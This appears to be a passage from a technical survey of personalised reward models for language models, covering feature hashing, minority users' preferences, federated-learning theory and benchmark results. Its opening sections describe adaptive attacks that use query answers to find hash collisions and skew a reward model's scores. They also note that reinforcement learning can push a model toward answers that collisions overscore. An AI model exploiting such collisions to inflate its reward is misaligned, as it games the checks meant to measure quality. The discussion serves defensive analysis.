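The bounds hold only for inputs and identities that do not depend on the hash functions. Someone who knows the hash function can work out which slots a word or an account name will use, so collisions may no longer be rare. The Cauchy–Schwarz limit still applies. For a difference vector of length 1 whose features do not collide with each other, the error in the personal copy is at most ‖W‖, the length of the vector that the other sets of weights leave in the slots. The typical error is ‖W‖/√m, which is 2,048 times smaller with m = 2²² slots.

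A real attack may not come close to this limit, but developers can no longer rely on the smaller figure. A cap on the weights still helps, because it reduces ‖W‖. Storing each user's weights in consecutive slots makes the problem worse, because two account names with the same starting slot then share every slot.

### Secret keys

The standard remedy is to compute the slots and signs from a secret key as well as the word and the user's identity. The method can then be public, like the hash function that Attenberg and colleagues used in their experiments. As long as no outsider knows the key and the inputs don't depend on the system's earlier outputs, the slots are effectively random again and the bounds apply.

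Those earlier outputs are the difficulty because they depend on the key. Researchers have studied this problem for CountSketch, which hashes a vector into several separate rows of slots, using new hash functions for each row. Feature hashing is like CountSketch with one row. CountSketch usually estimates an entry of the original vector by taking the median of the estimates from its rows. If the inputs do not depend on earlier answers, the number of queries it can answer accurately grows exponentially with the number of rows.

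When inputs are adaptive, meaning they may depend on earlier answers, the number of queries a sketch can answer grows much more slowly with its size. In their first paper on this, Cohen and colleagues proved that a number of queries proportional to the number of rows is enough to find an input on which the median method fails. In their simulations, about five queries per row produced an input whose systematic error was as large as its normal noise, so a sketch with 100 rows could answer only about 500 queries before this happened. They then designed a sketch that adds noise to its answers to hide the hash functions. The number of adaptive queries it can answer grows with the square of its size.

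*Tricking the Hashing Trick* (Cohen, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) shows that no other way of reading a CountSketch can do much better. An attacker can defeat any estimator that is correct on ordinary inputs, including one for inner products, with a number of queries that is roughly the square of the number of rows. For 100 rows, that is about 10,000 queries, up to a constant factor. The attacker does not need to know the estimator or the key.

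In both papers, only the final input depends on earlier answers. Those answers need not include numerical estimates, so hiding the exact scores from users is not a complete defence. The first paper suggests that someone might find a harmful input just by watching the system operate normally.

These query counts do not transfer directly to a hashed reward model, which scores inputs with trained weights and has no median over rows. But the model shares features that make CountSketch vulnerable. CountSketch is protected against inputs with few enough nonzero entries because it can recover them exactly, but the difference vectors in a reward model are dense. The first attack also relies on borderline inputs, and best-of-N sampling may often choose between answers with nearly equal scores.

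Inputs can be adaptive even when no user is hostile. Reinforcement learning updates the language model using earlier scores, which depend on the hash function, so the model's later answers depend on it too. If collisions make some kind of answer score too high, training may make the model produce more answers of that kind. A secret key does not prevent this, because training needs only the scores.

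### Replacing the hash function

Developers can limit how much anyone learns from the outputs by changing the key regularly. In theory, using a new hash function for every query would remove the problem completely, but a reward model can't work that way because its mixed weights can't be separated and moved to new slots. To change the key, developers have to keep all the users' comparisons and retrain the hashed vector.

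Several independently hashed vectors, each used for a limited number of queries, would allow longer intervals between changes, but each additional vector takes more memory. With 400,000 users and 2,048 features, 195 vectors of 2²² slots take up as much space as storing every user's weights separately, which avoids collisions altogether.

Changing the key can help users harmed by an unlucky collision, because their errors change with the slots. It has no effect on false labels, because retraining uses the same comparisons. A user with very large weights keeps them after the change, and the interference they cause moves to other slots.

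## When users' preferences conflict

If 30 accounts mark a newsletter as legitimate, the effect on the filter is the same whether a spammer runs them or 30 people enjoy the newsletter. Honest users can therefore change each other's scores as much as hostile users can, but developers have no reason to exclude the honest ones.

Two honest users conflict on a comparison if they make opposite choices because they want different things. In the Bradley–Terry model, this means that their true margins have opposite signs. A single pair of opposite choices does not establish a conflict, because choices are noisy. A user with a margin of 0.2 picks the lower-scoring answer 45% of the time, so two users with identical weights make opposite choices on that comparison about half the time. This noise averages out over repeated choices, but a conflict does not.

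Conflicts can also arise within a single user's choices rather than between users. For example, a user may prefer short answers at work and long ones when studying. If the prompt reveals the purpose, the features can include it, and one set of weights can represent both preferences. If it doesn't, the choices look like noise, and the user's fitted weight for length falls between the two preferences.

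### Disagreement and interference

Suppose users differ only in how they weight one feature, such as length. Each user's complete weight is +1 or −1, and the global weight is the average over users. If the population splits 50/50, the global weight is 0 and every user needs a personal correction of size 1. If it splits 95/5 in favour of +1, the global weight is 0.9, so each user in the majority needs a correction of 0.1 and each user in the minority needs −1.9.

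The mean squared correction is the variance V of users' weights. It is 1 for the even split and 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 3.61 = 0.19 for the 95/5 split. Interference depends on the sum of the squared lengths of all users' corrections, which is NV. For a difference vector of length 1, the typical interference from both copies is √(2NV/m).

The table applies this formula to 433,167 users and 2²² slots, assuming that length is a direction spread evenly over 2,048 entries of the feature vector. Each user's error is then the sum of many small errors from collisions.

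| Split | Global weight | Majority's correction | Minority's correction | Mean squared correction | Typical interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 80/20 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1.6 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 95/5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.9 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 99/1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

If two answers differ only in length, every user's true margin is +1 or −1. Interference then reverses about 1.4% of predictions in the even split and fewer than one in a million in the 95/5 split. Theorem 7 of Weinberger and colleagues holds in both cases because it depends on how large the numbers in the slots are, not on what made them large. Disagreement makes them larger. To keep interference constant, developers must increase the number of slots in proportion to NV, so the even split needs 5.3 times as many slots as the 95/5 split.

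In the 95/5 split, the minority's corrections make up 95% of the total squared length. The minority therefore causes most of the interference, but the interference affects everyone's scores equally.

### How long a minority user gets the majority's answer

These figures assume that every user has the right correction, but the penalty λ shrinks corrections when data are scarce. Suppose a user with n comparisons gets n/(n + λ) of the full correction. This is the average result under squared loss if each comparison gives a noisy numerical margin instead of a choice.

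In the 95/5 split, a minority user's fitted weight is then

0.9 − 1.9 × n/(n + λ).

The fitted weight stays positive, and the model predicts the wrong choice, until the user's number of comparisons, n, exceeds 0.9λ. With λ = 10 and six comparisons, the fitted weight is 0.19, although the user's true weight is −1. The prediction becomes correct only with the tenth comparison.

Real choices contain less information, so the switch takes more comparisons. A user with a margin of −1 picks the preferred answer 73% of the time. When the fitted margin is zero, each choice pulls it up or down with strength 0.5, so the average pull towards the user's preference is only 0.23. The threshold rises to about 3.9λ comparisons, or 39 when λ = 10.

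For numerical margins, the threshold in this example is always λ times the global weight, which is 0.6λ for an 80/20 split and 0.02λ for a 51/49 split. The bias from shrinkage therefore reverses a minority user's predictions for longest when the split is lopsided, whereas interference is largest when the population splits evenly.

This bias comes from the penalty on the personal part. It is an error in the weights themselves, not distortion or interference, so the minority user would get the majority's answer even if every weight had its own slot. It isn't shared-estimation error either, because 0.9 is exactly the average of the users' weights.

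### Too few shared features

If a model's shared features leave out one of a user's tastes, more data from that user cannot help the model learn it. For example, the synthetic users of Barreto and colleagues each like or dislike 13 properties of an answer. Suppose a model's features are six of these properties, and answers vary equally and independently in all 13. Even with perfect weights, the model captures only 6/13 of the squared length of a user's true weight vector, so the cosine of the angle between the model's weight vector and the true one is √(6/13), or 0.68. If the differences between answers are normally distributed, the model predicts at most 74% of choices correctly.

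Barreto and colleagues also varied the probability p that a user likes each property. At p = 0.95 users split 95/5 on each one, and at p = 0.5 they split evenly. Both the single model and the reward-feature model were more accurate when users agreed more. With at least 32 learned features, however, the reward-feature model lost almost no accuracy as disagreement increased. It probably needed more than 13 features because it had to learn them from choices instead of using the true properties.

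### When users' gradients oppose each other

Conflicting preferences can also disrupt the training of the shared network by producing conflicting gradients, which Choi and colleagues call "conflicting descent directions". If a single model has a margin of zero, and one user chooses the long answer while another chooses the short one, the two gradients with respect to the margin each have size 0.5 and opposite signs, so they cancel.

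Personal weights can remove this conflict. In a reward-feature model, each user's pull on a shared feature is multiplied by that user's weight. The user with weight +1 contributes (+0.5) × (+1) and the user with weight −1 contributes (−0.5) × (−1), so both choices increase the difference in the feature between the two answers. This works only once the weights have the right signs. If the model still has the majority's sign for a minority user, that user's choices reduce the difference in the feature that would have represented their preferences.

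The CoPL model of Choi and colleagues gives different groups of users different adapters to reduce opposing gradients. In tests with simulated users, replacing the adapters with one larger shared adapter lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 62.7% with two groups, and from 62.6% to 62.3% with four. Replacing the embeddings that mix linked users' data lowered it to 62.1% and 56.8%, respectively. Identifying similar users therefore contributed more than separating their updates, at least with four groups.

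Choi and colleagues also separated the test pairs on which the two groups agreed from those on which they disagreed. A single model predicted 74.5% of choices correctly where the groups agreed and 49.9% where they disagreed. With two groups of equal size, any single model must score about 50% where they disagree, because each prediction is right for one group and wrong for the other. Variational preference learning could in principle have done better, since it represents each user separately, but it scored only 50.3% on these pairs. This failure is not visible in the two models' overall accuracies, 61.8% and 61.1%.

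### Arguments against a single reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue that it is impossible to align a language model with diverse users through one reward model. Their first premise is that people belong to groups with different probabilities of choosing an answer, so that pooled data contain the average of these probabilities, weighted by group size. The second is that a single reward model fitted to these data reproduces the average. The fitted parameters then differ from those that suit a distinctive group by at least

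ε(1 − s)/(4D),

where s is the group's share of the population, D is the greatest length of a feature vector, and ε measures how much further the group is from a reference group than any other group is.

In the 95/5 example, fitting a single Bradley–Terry model gives a weight of 0.89, which is off by 1.89 for the minority. The bound guarantees an error of at least 0.22 if the two answers have feature values of ½ and −½. This bound is loose, but it correctly implies that more data will not remove the error.

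The last premise concerns reinforcement learning, which maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Chakraborty and colleagues make assumptions about this objective under which any error in the reward produces a language model that is worse for the group than one trained on the group's own reward. They conclude that small groups with distinctive preferences lose the most.

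One experiment used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the model correctly predicted 71.6% of the first group's choices and 42.0% of the second's, which is worse than chance.

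Giving each user a separate reward avoids the second premise, so the result is not an argument against combining shared and per-user parameters. But Chakraborty and colleagues point out that separate rewards don't determine what a single language model should do when it has to serve everyone. They propose maximising the reward of whichever group gets the least. In the +1/−1 example with two possible answers, and ignoring the drift penalty, this means giving each answer half the time, whether the minority is 5% or 50% of users. A system that picks answers using each user's own scores doesn't need this compromise.

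A second argument is that a single reward gives too little weight to people with strong preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) assumes that choices depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects them but is missing from the data, such as who the annotator was. It uses the result that a single reward fitted to such data ranks answers by Borda count, which is how often an answer would win against a randomly chosen alternative, averaged over the hidden contexts. Under this ranking, an answer gains little more from being strongly preferred than from being slightly preferred.

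Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of low-income students who care strongly about information on Pell Grants, a form of US student aid. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an answer with this information is worth 10 points more than an answer without it to 20% of students, and 1 point less to the other 80%. The average gain is 1.2 points. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group chooses this answer almost every time and the second group chooses it 27% of the time. It therefore wins only 42% of pooled comparisons, so a single reward model gives it the lower score.

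The ranking can even go against a majority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count may fail to choose an answer that beats every other answer head to head. Suppose three users rank three answers A, B, C, and two users rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. If the data contain each pair equally often, a single Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score. One score per answer cannot reproduce all three percentages, so the second premise of Chakraborty and colleagues also holds only approximately with more than two answers.

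Per-user parameters give the model one piece of hidden context, the user's identity, but other context, such as the user's purpose, may stay hidden. When people have to share an answer, personal scores also don't show whose preference should count for more, because scores for different users are not on a common scale.

### All shared or all separate

If one reward is wrong for some users, developers could stop sharing altogether. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, studied when this is the right choice. In federated learning, many users train models together while their data stay on their own devices, but the theorem concerns only how accurate the results can be. Let R² be the mean squared distance of users' true weight vectors from their average, which is the mean squared correction in the table above. The theorem depends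 on four premises:

1. The loss is bounded and smooth, and it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Logistic regression is likely to satisfy this only if each user supplies more comparisons than there are weights.
2. All users supply similar numbers of comparisons.
3. Developers know nothing about how users differ beyond a limit on R².
4. A method is as good as its worst case, and constant factors do not count.

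Under these premises, no method can guarantee an average excess loss, meaning loss above that of each user's best weights, smaller than the order of

min(1/n, R²) + 1/(nN).

A global model achieves an error of R² + 1/(nN), and separate models achieve 1/n. Up to constants, the global model is therefore optimal when R² is below about 1/n, and separate models are optimal when it is above.

For the 95/5 split with one weight per user, the threshold is about five comparisons. Chen and colleagues' bound for logistic regression contains d/n instead of 1/n, which raises the threshold to about 168 comparisons for 32 weights. PRISM participants had only about six dialogues each. This fits the finding that a single model was hard to beat on PRISM, although six comparisons are also too few to satisfy the first premise.

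Developers can use the result without knowing R² by training both kinds of model, testing them on held-out comparisons and keeping the better one.

However, a low average loss can hide a large loss for the minority. Chen and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem in which R² limits every user's distance from the average. In the 95/5 split, the mean squared distance is 0.19, but each minority user's squared distance is 3.61. With 32 weights and 100 comparisons per user, d/n is 0.32. A global model is then better on average, so choosing by average test error would select it, even though separate models are much better for the minority.

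### The case for combining them

The w₀ + wᵤ design lies between these extremes. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding from the theorem that it is unnecessary, because constant factors matter in practice. They also analysed FedProx, a federated method that, like the w₀ + wᵤ design, penalises each user's squared distance from a global model. Their guarantee for FedProx is weaker than the best possible when disagreement is moderate, but they suspect that this is a weakness of the proof and conjecture that the method is optimal.

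A later paper, *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees* (2024), uses the fact that every correction in the same objective can be set to zero. The fitted personal models therefore never have a higher total training loss than the best single model. This guarantee does not extend to new comparisons, where corrections fitted to little data can make predictions worse.

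The +1/−1 example shows how much the constants can matter. Suppose each user in the 95/5 split supplies five numerical margins, each with noise of variance 1. The table gives the average squared error in a user's weight for four methods, assuming the global weight is exact.

| Method | Majority user | Minority user | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global weight only | 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.19 |
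| Separate weights | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Global weight plus correction, λ = 5.3 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Choosing between two known types | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

With the best λ, 1/V, the combined model halves the average error. In this setting, its error is never less than half that of the better extreme, so a theorem that ignores constants cannot show the gain. For the minority, however, the combined model's error is five times that of separate weights.

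In the last row, developers know not only how far apart users are but also that every weight is either +1 or −1, so they only have to decide which type each user belongs to. Five noisy margins are enough to identify about 94% of minority users, even after allowing for how rare they are. The choice of what to share across users therefore matters as much as the amount shared, and an average of opposite preferences is a poor starting point for users at either extreme.

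*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) applies this idea to subpopulations. MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward model for each group, so a small group's model has little data to learn from. SharedRep-RLHF instead learns a set of traits from everybody's comparisons and describes each group by its weights on them. As in LoRe, these weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Like MaxMin-RLHF, it then trains a single language model to raise the reward of the group whose reward is lowest, so it aims for fairness between groups rather than personalised answers for individuals. The analysis assumes that developers know which group each annotator belongs to.

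A small group needs enough data of its own to estimate its weights on the shared traits, even when the whole dataset is large. Mukherjee and colleagues state that the error in every group's reward shrinks with the size of the entire dataset, however small the group. This cannot hold in general, because they describe MaxMin-RLHF as the special case in which groups share no traits, and in that case no amount of majority data gives any information about the minority's weights. Their proof relies on treating the error in one group's weights as if it were the same for all groups.

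Their experiments support sharing more modestly. In the first, a language model wrote film reviews. The simulated majority wanted short reviews, while the minority's score gave 70% of its weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, SharedRep-RLHF achieved a minority score of 0.69, compared with 0.59 for MaxMin-RLHF and 0.81 for a model trained with the true rewards. When the minority supplied 20%, SharedRep-RLHF scored 0.73 and MaxMin-RLHF scored 0.67.

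The second task, school mathematics, involved a sharper conflict. Both groups gave 20% of the weight to correct answers, but the majority gave the rest to brevity and the minority to detailed step-by-step explanations. SharedRep-RLHF scored higher than the separate reward models when the minority supplied 1%, 5% or 10% of the data (0.29 against 0.14 at 5%). The separate models scored higher at 15% (0.32 against 0.28) and 20% (0.30 against 0.27).

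One would expect this pattern if sharing helps groups with little data and holds back those with enough of their own. However, the evidence is weak because the scores do not change steadily with the amount of data. The separate models' score fell from 0.24 to 0.14 when the minority's share rose from 1% to 5%, which suggests that chance differences between training runs were large.

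## Measuring interference in practice

An average over users cannot show whether sharing parameters harms some of them. Suppose separate models predict 65% of every user's choices correctly, and sharing parameters raises this to 69% for nine users in ten but lowers it to 45% for the tenth. The average rises to 66.6%, even though predictions for one user in ten are worse than chance. Accuracy also doesn't reflect errors that shrink the reward margin between two responses without changing its sign, and these errors can still affect reinforcement learning.

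### Tests that an average cannot replace

Developers can train a second model with no parameters shared between users and compare the two models user by user. This comparison measures the net effect of sharing, which is positive whenever the benefit outweighs the harm. If users supply very little data, models trained separately for each user are so poor that almost any shared model beats them.

When users have no common structure, sharing parameters between them has no benefit. If sharing then makes predictions worse than separate models do, the difference measures the harm from interference.

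A third test fits a user's personal parameters to another user's history. If the model still predicts the first user's preferences just as well, the personal parameters contain no information about that user.

Results for the worst-served users also help, but chance can make them look worse than they are. Suppose every user has a true accuracy of 65% and ten test comparisons. The lowest-scoring tenth of users would then average about 37%, close to the 38% that Cai and colleagues measured on PRISM, even though the model serves everyone equally well. The remedy is to use half of each user's test comparisons to find the worst-served users and the other half to measure their accuracy. In the example, their accuracy on the second half would average 65%.

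None of the personalised systems tested below hashes its users' weights, so the tests can reveal harm from shared-estimation error and the pull towards the average, but not from collisions. The same tests would work on a hashed model, where collisions would add to the harm.

### Users with nothing in common

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) combines a no-sharing comparison with a population that has no common structure. Its main setting is a mathematics tutor with six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs or worked examples. Students arrive one after another and ask 24 questions each. For every question, the system picks two styles, and the student chooses between the two answers. A score of 0 means the system did no better than picking styles at random, and 100 means it always showed the student's two favourites.

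CODuel fits a distribution of tastes to the students who have finished and uses that distribution as the starting point for the next student. The version without transfer gives every student the same neutral starting point and learns only from that student's own choices.

Puech and colleagues also tested rival methods. HierTS assumes that users' weights are normally distributed around a common mean, which is the assumption behind the squared penalty in the w₀ + wᵤ design. COLDB pools the comparisons of users who seem alike. The pooled model fits one set of weights to everybody. The table gives the scores for three groups of 350 students. The last column gives the increase in regret relative to no transfer in a separate numerical simulation of 300 users whose weights have no common centre or direction. Regret measures how far the displayed answers fall short of the best available.

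| Method | Eight new student profiles | Students with mixed traits | Mixed traits plus quirks | Extra regret with no common structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 30 | 27 | 28 | – |
| Pooled model | 17 | 31 | 33 | 112% |
| HierTS | 23 | 37 | 38 | 97% |
| COLDB | 22 | 38 | 38 | 107% |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 | 0% |

HierTS and COLDB do better than the version without transfer on two of the three groups but worse on the first. The average over all three groups doesn't show this harm, since both methods score about 33, compared with 28 for no transfer. In the first group, differences between profiles account for 50% of the variation in how much students like each style, compared with 30% to 35% in the other groups, so the population mean is a poor starting point for most students in that group.

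Across both noise levels in the simulation, rival methods that share data increased regret by 48% to 207%. Not all of this increase reflects damage to personal weights, because the largest came from the pooled model, which does not adapt to individuals. HierTS also picks styles partly at random to explore, which may explain some of its regret.

A comparison within CODuel avoids these complications. CODuel's gate lets it use the population only while the population predicts finished students' choices better than the no-transfer learner does. On the population with no common structure, regret stayed within 1% of the version without transfer when the gate was on, and was 13% higher without the gate. Developers of a reward model could run the same check continuously, because it needs only both models' predictions from before each choice.

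For a second control, Puech and colleagues shuffled the teaching-style labels separately for each student, so a taste for proofs in one student might correspond to a taste for analogies in another. CODuel again did about as well as no transfer, this time with or without the gate.

On the three main groups, transfer reduced CODuel's regret by 23% to 26%. The benefit grew from about 15% in the first quarter of arrivals to between 27% and 31% in the last. It also varied between profiles, with CODuel gaining 23 points over CoLSTIM, which learns each student separately, for an adult returning to study but only four for a student retaking the course. Puech and colleagues offer no guarantee against harmful transfer.

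A language model simulated all these students, each from a short written profile. Two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons by hand. The model agreed with one of them 74% of the time and with the other 73%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 70% of the time. This is evidence that the model interpreted the profiles much as the researchers did, but not that real students differ in the same ways.

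### Another user's history

Sui and colleagues, who found that private adapters overlap a good deal, also tested how much a user's history reveals about that user. They used records from two classification tasks in LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models. For each example, they calculated which small change to the language model's internal representation would reduce its error. They then measured how closely the changes suggested by a user's history matched those needed for the same user's new queries.

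Sui and colleagues repeated this with the history of a random other user as donor, and then with a donor whose labels matched the original user's. The second donor matters because two people who assign the same labels can look alike without sharing any tastes. For the same reason, the researchers first removed the part of each change that was typical of its label. A user's own history still pointed in a helpful direction at all eight layers they examined and in both tasks, while the donors' histories did not.

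Another measurement ranked eight directions that many users' adapters share by how much strengthening each one would help with a given query. The rankings for two queries from the same user had an average correlation of 0.145 on one task and 0.400 on the other, compared with 0.008 and 0.059 for queries from different users. So there is a personal signal, but it is weak on the first task. Differences between queries from the same user accounted for 83% of the variation on that task and 61% on the other.

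A further control compared directions taken from real users' adapters with directions from random partitions of the same size. The real users' directions accounted for 14 to 21 percentage points more of other users' adapters. The random partitions' directions also accounted for a substantial share, so some of the overlap between adapters comes from the task rather than from similarities between people.

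These results concern language-model adapters. For a reward model, developers could fit the per-user weights to a donor's comparisons and test them on the user's choices. In a hashed model, they could score the user's comparisons with the donor's tag. A suitable donor would agree with the majority as often as the user does, since otherwise the test might detect only that one of them has more conventional preferences.

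### Minority users and the cost to safety

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets in which users disagree to very different degrees. P-SOUPS has six simulated users with deliberately opposed tastes, and at least one of them disagrees with the others on every pair of responses. In their version of PersonalLLM, eight existing reward models stand in for users, and at least one disagrees on 87% of pairs. The third dataset contains the choices of the five most active human annotators of Reddit TL;DR, who disagree on 49% of pairs.

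The methods differed by as much as 36% when users strongly disagreed. On TL;DR, all but one performed about equally well. The exception, which retrieves a user's past choices and puts them in the prompt, was close to random guessing. The personalised reward model of Li and colleagues, which combines a shared network with a learned vector for each user, performed best on all three datasets and beat separate models for each user by up to 6%.

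Results for individual users are less favourable. One simulated user in PersonalLLM agrees with the majority on only 33% of pairs. A single reward model did not capture this user's preferences, while a separate model captured them well. The model with shared parameters performed best on average but was only partly successful for this user. Sharing therefore reduced the user's accuracy, which is the kind of loss the no-sharing comparison is meant to detect. The comparison was fair to separate models because each dataset had only a handful of users and between 53,000 and 333,000 samples in total, which gave each model enough training data.

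Dong and colleagues also tried a kind of donor test, giving each new user the complete reward model of the most similar existing user. This did only slightly better than a single model for everybody. With so few existing users to choose from, the most similar one may not have been very similar.

They also measured how personalisation affects abilities that everyone needs. They fine-tuned a reward model, already trained for safety and reasoning, on individual users' choices and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. Performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% with the two simulated datasets and hardly changed with TL;DR. Each model was fine-tuned for one user, so other users' data cannot have caused the loss. Training on one person's tastes overwrote what the model had learned, and more sharing might have prevented this. Cai and colleagues later warned that a reward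 model fitted only to one user's feedback may amplify extreme preferences. They suggested adding a shared safety model to filter the outputs, but did not measure how well this would work.

Later results with real users are less encouraging about personalisation itself. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) retested several methods on 139 new PRISM users who each supplied about 15 comparisons. On the full test set, a single model predicted 64.5% of choices correctly, close to the 64.2% that Cai and colleagues measured. PReF reached 62.7%, PAL 62.5%, and LoRe 56.5% or 60.3%, depending on how it was trained. A small separate network for each user, built on shared features, scored 49.7%, no better than guessing.

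This contradicts the ten-point lead that Bose and colleagues reported for LoRe on PRISM, although the base models differed. Rezk and colleagues blame missing baselines, inconsistent dataset choices and published code that does not reproduce the reported results. The near-chance score of the separate networks also shows how weak the no-sharing comparison is when data are scarce. For example, PAL beats those networks by 13 points but does worse than a model that ignores the user.

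### Holding general quality equal

A reward model can predict many choices correctly by recognising good answers, without knowing anything about the user. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Personalized RewardBench*, a benchmark of 2,830 questions, each from a different user, about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with a list of points that the user wanted an answer to cover. A language model wrote two answers to each question, one to cover these points and one to avoid them.

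Five people rated the answers from 1 to 5. The preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for covering the user's points, and the rejected ones averaged 1.4 to 1.5. The two were similar in general quality. Both scored high for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, though the rejected answers scored 0.3 to 0.7 lower.

The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time without any information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute such above-chance scores to overlap between what individual users want and what most people want. The small gap in quality may also contribute. A classifier given only the frequencies of function words, such as "the" and "of", reached 61% to 65%. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that style alone cannot separate the answers reliably, but several reward models scored in the same range.

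Gemini's accuracy rose to 98–99% when it received the user's list of points. The answers are therefore easy to tell apart, and the remaining errors of ordinary reward models come mostly from missing information about the user.

Describing the user based on past questions was much less effective. Ma and colleagues trained five kinds of reward model with and without such descriptions. The descriptions improved 12 of 15 results for models with 8 billion parameters, but only five for models with 3 billion. The best of these models reached about 71%, below Gemini without any information about the user.

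The benchmark tests whether a model can use personal information at all. The users' questions are real, but the answers and the preferences between them are constructed. The benchmark also has only one question per user, so it cannot show whether one user's data harmed another's scores.

### From better scores to better answers

Predicting choices is useful only if it leads to better answers. Ma and colleagues tested whether it does, using six general reward models. They used each one to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and in a second test they used it for reinforcement learning. A larger language model then judged how well the answers covered the users' points.

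The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on Ma and colleagues' benchmark and the quality of the answers it was used to produce was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Two older personalised benchmarks reached at most 0.14. With six models, a rank correlation has to be about 0.89 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, so Ma and colleagues' description of their benchmark as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will perform in use is too strong. The model with the highest benchmark accuracy came first in both tests, but the model with the lowest accuracy came second in both.

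Rezk and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion with personalised reward models. They used reward-guided decoding, in which the language model proposes several possible next words and the system adds the reward model's score to the probability of each. They then checked whether the combined score still ranked the user's preferred answer above the rejected one. How well a reward model predicted choices said little about how well it did on this test. The rank correlations were between 0.08 and 0.31 on a version of TL;DR with a simple two-way difference in style, and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM. (They used Kendall's coefficient, which usually gives lower values than the one Ma and colleagues used.)

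Rezk and colleagues built a dataset from researchers' abstracts and paper titles to test the generated text itself. The researcher's own title counts as preferred, and the title of a similar paper counts as rejected. They scored generated titles by how many words they shared with the real one. With the largest language model, titles scored 45.96 using a single reward model with 85% accuracy and 45.97 using LoRe, which had 66% accuracy. Putting some of the researcher's past examples in the prompt, without any reward model, gave 48.90.

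Accuracy may still have value despite the identical scores. The single model, LoRe and a third method stayed within 0.05 points of one another for all four sizes of language model, which suggests that the reward hardly affected the choice of words. Reward models trained on complete answers may also be unreliable on unfinished ones, as Rezk and colleagues acknowledge. And since a model with no information about the researcher can pick the right title 85% of the time, this task leaves little room for personalisation to help.

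Scoring complete answers may work better. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares a personalised ranking model with four general reward models on nine datasets. When each model chose from 64 candidate answers, the personalised model's choices were closest to the users' own texts on all nine datasets, beating the best general model by 0.010 to 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some general models chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew. Part of the personalised model's lead may come from training on the right kind of text, because the general models were built for other purposes.

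The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found a weak link between accuracy and the quality of the language model's answers, so developers who want to know whether interference harms users would have to examine those answers as well as the scores.

### The errors that the theorems bound

None of these studies measures distortion or interference as the theorems define them. They measure accuracy, regret or similarity to a text, which also depend on how good the weights are. The clearest evidence of harm from sharing comes from Puech and colleagues' simulation and the minority user in PersonalLLM, and both use simulated users. On PRISM, where real people made the choices, the tests show only that personalised models did worse than a single model.

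Measuring the bounded errors in a hashed reward model would be fairly easy and take no retraining. Developers could invent 1,000 new user identities and compute how much the tagged copy adds to a margin for each. The spread of these values is the typical interference for a user with no data. It should match the predicted ‖wₕ‖‖z‖/√m, and 1,000 identities are enough to measure it to within about 2%.

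For users with data, developers could train the model twice on the same comparisons in the same order, with a different secret key each time. Any difference between a user's two margins is then due to collisions. Half the average squared difference estimates the variance of the combined distortion and interference, after any correction by training. Estimating this separately for each user would also show who is most affected. The method misses errors that are the same under every key, such as any tendency for collisions to shrink all margins. Detecting those errors requires a model without hashing.

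To find out how much one user affects the others, developers would have to retrain the model without that user's comparisons and see whose margins change. This measures influence through every route, including shared parameters and collisions, and works with any of the designs. Repeating it for hundreds of thousands of users would take far too much compute, but developers could test a sample that includes the most active accounts to see whether a few people are changing everyone else's scores.
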